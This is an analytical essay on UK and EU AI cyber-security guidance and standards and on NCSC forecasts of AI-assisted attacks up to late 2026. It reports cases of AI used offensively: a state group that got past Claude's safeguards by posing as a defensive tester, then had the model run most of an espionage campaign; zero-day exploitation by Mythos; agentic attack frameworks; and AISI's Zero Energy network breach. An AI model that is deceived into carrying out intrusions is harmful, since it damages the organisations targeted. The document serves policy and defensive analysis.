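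Joe Jarnecki of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, gave The Record an example of voluntary advice failing. Makers of connected devices stopped shipping them with easily guessed default passwords only after the government passed a law against it. The fix was cheap and well understood, so the makers should have been easy to persuade, whereas securing an AI system is harder and costs more.

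### The case for starting with guidance

The clearest advantage of guidance is speed. The Guidelines came out within months of Cameron's Chatham House speech. By contrast, the European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, the final law appeared in July 2024, and its rules for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Agencies can also revise guidance without returning to a legislature. Claire W wrote in *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI* that the NCSC and CISA had promised regular reviews.

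Agreement among 18 countries is also useful because a company that sells in London, Tokyo and Washington can work from one text. But governments found it easier to agree because they were not committing to enforce anything, so the number of signatures is poor evidence that any of them would have accepted binding rules.

Hughes also saw a case against regulation, telling Dark Reading that compliance can be bureaucratic and shut out younger companies. He hoped some suppliers would use good security as a selling point, but Whitehouse's account of the market gives little reason to expect many to do so. A better defence of the Guidelines is that somebody had to describe good practice before anyone could test or require it, and later standards built on them.

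### From guidance to a standard

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) based a proposed code of practice on the Guidelines. It consulted on the proposal from May to August 2024 and says it received 123 responses. According to *New AI Cyber Security Code of Practice published*, 80% of respondents supported DSIT's approach.

DSIT published the finished AI Cyber Security Code of Practice on 31 January 2025. The Code is still voluntary. It has 13 principles and adds a fifth stage, the secure retirement of a system, to the original four. According to Hunton's *UK publishes AI cyber security code of practice and implementation guide*, an accompanying guide gives examples of compliance. These examples partly answer Thacker's complaint.

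The government then took the Code to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). ETSI first turned it into a technical specification that divided the 13 principles into 72 more detailed ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*. A full European standard, EN 304 223, followed in December 2025. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026) lists data poisoning and indirect prompt injection among the threats the standard covers.

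In *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI*, Issy Hall of DSIT explained that the standard turns the earlier principles into testable requirements and separates the duties of developers, the organisations that operate AI systems and those that look after the data. Hall also suggested that organisations refer to the standard when they buy AI products. This can give a voluntary standard some force, because a supplier that promises in a contract to meet it can be sued for failing to. In January 2026 ETSI was still developing its method for assessing whether a product conforms. Six months later, DSIT had yet to update its own Code to match the standard.

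Other governments produced their own versions. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency, which had signed the Guidelines, issued voluntary guidelines on securing AI systems in October 2024.

### Binding rules in late 2026

The EU has gone further by passing a law, the AI Act. The European Commission's *Article 15* sets out the Act's requirement that high-risk AI systems resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. It requires measures, "where appropriate", against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, deceptive inputs and attacks on confidentiality. Prompt injection is not named, though "deceptive inputs" could well cover it.

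Article 15 is binding, unlike the Guidelines, but it is hardly more exact. It too requires security measures to be "appropriate" to the circumstances and the risks. The EU planned to supply the detail through harmonised standards. A company that follows them is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of these standards, on quality management, according to the European Parliament. A company that follows EN 304 223 therefore does not yet benefit from that presumption.

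The delay was one reason the EU postponed the rules themselves. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reported. Article 15 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as employment, education and credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products such as machinery. An ordinary email assistant would probably not count as high-risk in either category, so the small company in the example could still decide for itself what was appropriate.

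Britain is moving more cautiously. Parliament carried its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill over to a new session in May 2026, according to Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026). In October the government announced measures on AI risks, including changes to legislation and new incident response, according to Muncaster's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (2026). Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that an amendment to the bill on 19 October would help the government find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with secondary legislation to follow. That would be useful, but learning from incidents is different from requiring companies to build AI securely. Jarnecki said in 2025 that the bill was mainly about protecting infrastructure and was not meant to settle the quality of technology products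 in general.

In June 2025, by contrast, US President Trump scrapped a rule that required companies selling software to the government to attest to CISA that the software was secure, The Record reported.

### How many companies have acted

DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), conducted between August and December 2025, found that about 31% of British businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it. Of these, 24% had security practices or processes to manage its risks, which is about 7% of all businesses. Among charities using, adopting or considering AI, the share was 27%.

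These figures are low, but they measure something slightly different from compliance with the Guidelines. Most of the businesses were probably buying AI, not selling it, and some were only considering it, so they had less reason to have practices in place yet. Secure by design is also supposed to protect customers who do very little to protect themselves. But customers who don't ask about security give suppliers no commercial reason to provide it, and only 15% of businesses in the survey, and 48% of large ones, reviewed the risks from their immediate suppliers.

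Only 1% of businesses named the NCSC when asked where they got cyber security advice. That probably understates its influence, since 27% used outside consultants or IT providers, who may pass on its advice.

A smaller survey, conducted for DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026), offers some support for that explanation. It covered 50 companies that sell AI security services, a little under half of the market. When prompted, 92% knew of the Code and 86% knew of the ETSI standard, and half referred to these documents when creating or selling their services. The Guidelines have therefore reached many of the specialists, at least through their successors. About 51% said legislation would help or encourage them to expand what they offered, and 70% said the same of greater demand from clients. Support for legislation is unsurprising among security companies, since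 they would profit from a law that obliged others to buy their services. Neither survey measured how many AI developers follow the Guidelines, which would be the most direct evidence of whether voluntary guidance has worked.

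## How AI helps attackers: the NCSC's forecasts and what followed

In her June 2023 speech at Chatham House, Cameron warned that LLMs make it easier to write convincing spear-phishing emails, which trick a particular person into revealing a password or opening a malicious file. She expected hostile states and criminals to use AI to improve their existing methods. Seven months later, the NCSC published a forecast that applied the same idea to every stage of an attack.

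### The January 2024 forecast

The NCSC published its forecast, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, on 24 January 2024, near the end of Cameron's term. Its analysts drew on classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic work and public sources. Outsiders cannot check the classified intelligence, so they have to judge the forecast mainly by how accurate its predictions proved. The forecast covers attackers' use of AI but not attacks on AI systems.

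The analysts expressed likelihood in words that have fixed meanings in British intelligence work. The government guidance *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives the approximate ranges:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0% to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
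| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

Readers can easily misunderstand the words without the ranges. In *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, Kucharski reported on a quiz that asked people to put numbers on such phrases. Answers varied most for "realistic possibility". In an NCSC document, the phrase means slightly less likely than not.

The forecast covered the two years to January 2026, though some of its judgements covered shorter periods. For example, the NCSC thought advanced uses of AI in attacks were unlikely before 2025, which was less than a year away.

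The analysts also assumed that there would be no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI" in the period. They wrote that such a breakthrough could have significant implications for malware and for attacks on zero-days, which are software flaws with no fix yet. They defined transformative AI only as an advanced system with a transformative impact on society, and gave artificial general intelligence as an example. This loose definition makes the forecast harder to assess, because someone defending the forecast could call almost any impressive new model a breakthrough.

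### An attack from start to finish

An attacker begins with reconnaissance, researching the target to find a way in. The NCSC expected AI to make this quicker and more precise, including the search for devices that lack security updates. Phishing often comes next, to get a password or plant malware, and an LLM removes the spelling and translation mistakes that used to help people spot it. The attacker may also need malware or an exploit. Once inside, they move from the first computer to others (lateral movement) until they reach something valuable. Finally, they copy the data out, and AI can help them identify the valuable files in a large collection.

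The NCSC estimated the uplift, or improvement in ability, for three groups of attackers. The middle group included organised criminals, less capable states and companies that sell hacking services to governments.

| Step | Top states | Capable groups | Novices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Phishing and passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift, from a low base |
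| Malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift, from a low base |
| Lateral movement | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
| Stealing data | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

In the NCSC's scale, plain "uplift" ranks above "moderate uplift".

Novices had the most to gain from AI in phishing because they started with little skill and could use a public chatbot to make up for it, without training a model or understanding how one works. A state agency that already employed fluent writers would gain less.

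The NCSC thought AI could generate malware that evades security filters, but only if the AI was trained on good examples of exploits. Most attackers don't have a large collection of these, though the NCSC saw a realistic possibility that the most capable states did. It also expected attackers to keep relying on human experts to find flaws, write exploits and move through networks.

In the text, any limited uplift in malware and exploits would very probably go only to attackers who were already capable, but the table shows more uplift for novices than for capable groups. The phrase "from a low base" may explain the difference, since a chatbot that writes simple malware helps a beginner but not a professional. The NCSC was also almost certain that skilled groups would sell better tools, which novices could buy.

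The expected rise in ransomware followed largely from the phishing forecast. A gang has to get into a network before it can lock the data, and phishing is a common way in. The NCSC judged that criminals' use of AI to gain access would likely add to the global ransomware threat. According to the NCSC's press release, the National Crime Agency had found criminals already offering generative AI as a paid service.

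### "Evolutionary not revolutionary"

In the same press release Cameron called the emerging use of AI in cyber attacks "evolutionary not revolutionary". She meant that it enhanced existing threats such as ransomware but did not "transform the risk landscape in the near term".

That claim covers both attackers' methods and the risk to everyone else, and the risk can change even when the methods do not. If a familiar attack starts to take much less effort, criminals can use it on victims who were not worth targeting before, and the risk to those victims rises a great deal.

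Cameron did not define "the near term". The forecast she was presenting covered two years and assumed no breakthrough, so it is fair to read her remark with the same limits, and not as a prediction about late 2026.

### The May 2025 forecast

The NCSC published *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* in May 2025, more than a year after Cameron had left. It still expected AI to improve existing techniques more than to create new ones, but it now thought the most important development would very probably be AI-assisted discovery and exploitation of software flaws. The 2024 table had shown little uplift in that area for skilled attackers.

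The NCSC was most confident in its forecast about known flaws. When a company publishes a fix, it also tells attackers where the weakness is, and anyone who has not installed the update is exposed. The gap between disclosure and attack had already shrunk to days, and the NCSC was almost certain that AI would shrink it further. It also thought AI would very probably help skilled attackers find zero-days, if they could adapt a model for the purpose or build their own.

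The NCSC thought that advanced attacks automated from start to finish were unlikely by 2027, and that skilled people would have to stay involved. It also wrote that "technical surprise is likely", whereas its earlier forecast had assumed that AI would develop without a breakthrough.

### How the forecasts fared up to January 2026

A single outcome rarely shows that a probability was wrong, because events that the NCSC calls unlikely should still happen about three times in ten. Its "almost certain" judgements are a tougher test of its forecasting, since very few should turn out wrong.

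In 2024 the NCSC forecast that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks, and later that year it wrote in its annual review that criminals were using AI to do this (NCSC, 2024). The prediction was probably right, but the NCSC was assessing its own forecast, and it is hard to tell which attacks would have failed without AI. The ransomware judgement has the same problem. Ransomware was still the most pervasive threat to British organisations, according to the NCSC's *Risk facing UK widely underestimated*, but it had already been the most acute one before the forecast.

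Some evidence roughly fits the NCSC's forecast that AI would give novices a significant uplift from a low base. In 2026 the NCSC's technical director for AI security research, who goes by Kate, told Grant Powell of BCS, the British computing institute, that AI let more people attempt attacks, and faster. She had not seen a material shift in how sophisticated the attacks were. Some attackers appeared to have used AI to write code they didn't know enough to judge, and defenders caught them quickly.

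The forecast about advanced attacks correctly predicted the outcome, but part of its reasoning now looks wrong. In November 2025 Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. According to Paul, Weiss, in *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*, a Chinese state-sponsored group had tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The group persuaded Anthropic's model Claude that it was working for a security company on defensive tests, and Claude then carried out 80 to 90% of the operation by itself.

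The attacker was a state, as the NCSC had expected. But it used Anthropic's commercial model, so lacking a private library of exploits was not the barrier the NCSC had described. Expertise still mattered, and so did Anthropic's safeguards until the group persuaded the model to help. People did the remaining 10 to 20% of the work, which only just fits the NCSC's 2025 view that they would have to stay involved.

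The events of these two years fit Cameron's summary fairly well. The espionage campaign is the best evidence against it, because one group could pursue many targets with much less human work.

### Mythos and the return of the zero-day question

On 7 April 2026, less than three months after the first forecast expired, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. It limited the model to a few major technology companies under Project Glasswing, according to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* by the think tank IAPS. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* reports that Mythos had found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser without human help.

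The NCSC had expected this kind of work to depend on human experts in the near term. The 2025 forecast was more accurate because it put flaw-finding first. But it linked AI-assisted zero-day attacks to people who could fine-tune or build a specialised system, whereas Mythos was a general-purpose model.

Outside testers were more measured. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) called the model a step up at a time when AI hacking skills were already improving fast. Tom Quinn reported that AISI could not tell from its tests whether Mythos could attack well-defended systems.

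Sceptics also pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on a range of cyber benchmarks and that its release had caused no catastrophe. The research group Epoch AI examined the public evidence in June 2026, in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*. It found a large, real jump in the ability to write exploits, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. The improvement in finding flaws was less clear, because Glasswing's members had reported many more flaws but had also spent much more on looking for them. This distinction matters for defenders because a flaw that nobody can exploit does little harm.

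### The "marked rise" of autumn 2026

The agencies' language changed over the summer. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned in June 2026 that AI would fundamentally transform both attack and defence within months. That warning is hard to reconcile with the term "evolutionary", though it was a prediction and not a count of attacks.

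When the NCSC published its annual review on 3 November, companies were discovering many more flaws, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. The review covers the year to August 2026, in which the NCSC helped with 337 incidents and classed 80 as nationally significant, as The IT Nerd (2026) reported in *UK warns AI-powered ransomware will likely target critical infrastructure by 2028*. Most successful intrusions still relied on stolen passwords, deception or out-of-date software.

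Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, described attackers using "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets an AI model run hacking tools by itself. Security teams had designed these frameworks to test their own defences. Attackers paired them with cheap open models, which anyone can download, or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. The most prominent was Artex, which hackers had reportedly used to compromise the European Commission in October.

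Much of the NCSC's account supports Cameron. None of the weaknesses was new, the tools gave attackers nothing they didn't already have access to, and good ordinary security would have prevented nearly every attack the agency had seen. The attacks were also noisy, which made them easy to detect, although the NCSC warned that later frameworks might be stealthier.

But these facts are mostly about method. The NCSC also wrote that a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes. Many organisations had in effect relied on nobody bothering to look. Their risk has changed substantially, even though neither the lapse nor the attack is new. The autumn's attacks therefore support the first half of Cameron's remark better than the second.

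### Zero Energy

The strongest evidence against the description "evolutionary" comes from a test, not a real attack. On 1 December 2026 AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security, and its builders had not planted any route for an attacker to find. Each model started on a machine connected to the network but had no login details. It had to obtain the scrambled form of an administrator's password from the research division, which meant getting through much of the network.

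GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model released the same year, failed every time. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI had spent five months building the network, and its chief executive had expected it to hold much longer.

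GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168 per success. At that price, 1,000 attempts would cost about $168,000, which a criminal gang could afford, though real targets would differ in difficulty.

The models also did original research, forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its earlier simulated networks. This goes well beyond making old techniques faster, and it largely contradicts the 2024 estimate that AI would hardly help attackers move inside a network.

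*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several ways in which the test was easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. No security team was watching, some Windows protections were off, and the network was small, with no cloud services or real users. A misconfigured router also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. However, a human expert working with the models might have done even better.

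Zero Energy comes close to contradicting the NCSC's 2025 judgement that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027. If that judgement was about what AI can do, it looks wrong except on evading human defenders, but it may still hold if it was about what criminals and states actually do. The automated attacks the NCSC described in November targeted simple weaknesses, and the 2025 espionage campaign still needed people.

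The NCSC took a different tone from Cameron's in its response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The agency cautioned that the results did not prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation, as KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reported. But it said it was possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those without basic protections. It added that a risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date.

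### What defenders have gained

In 2024 the NCSC expected AI-aided defence to offset some of the threat, but wrote that more work was needed to know how much. By late 2026 the gains were large. Martin's report on the annual review quotes NCSC chief executive Richard Horne as saying that major companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that much of the internet runs on, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. The British government planned a four-week trial of AI that searches its networks for weaknesses, then expanded it to live government systems, where it found hundreds of potential problems, some critical.

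The NCSC argued in the review that defenders keep a structural advantage because they own the network and can monitor and change it. But David Chismon, one of its chief technology officers, expected attackers to benefit more in the short term because autonomous defences were not yet reliable enough. Both views are plausible. An attacker can adopt a new tool the day it appears and tolerate its failures, but a hospital cannot let an unproven agent shut down its computers.

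A fix also protects only the organisations that install it. The NCSC found that even state-linked hackers often got in through flaws that already had a patch. Many new patches at once could make this worse for slow organisations, because each patch helps attackers work out how to break into systems that lack it. The NCSC anticipated this in its 2025 forecast, where it warned of a "digital divide" between systems that keep pace with AI and a large number that do not.

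The NCSC now wants organisations to take unnecessary systems off the internet and patch the rest within hours. KBY Technologies reports that the NCSC expects open models to roughly match the ability of the models in the Zero Energy test during 2027. Developers of open models will not be able to withdraw access from an attacker who has already downloaded a copy.
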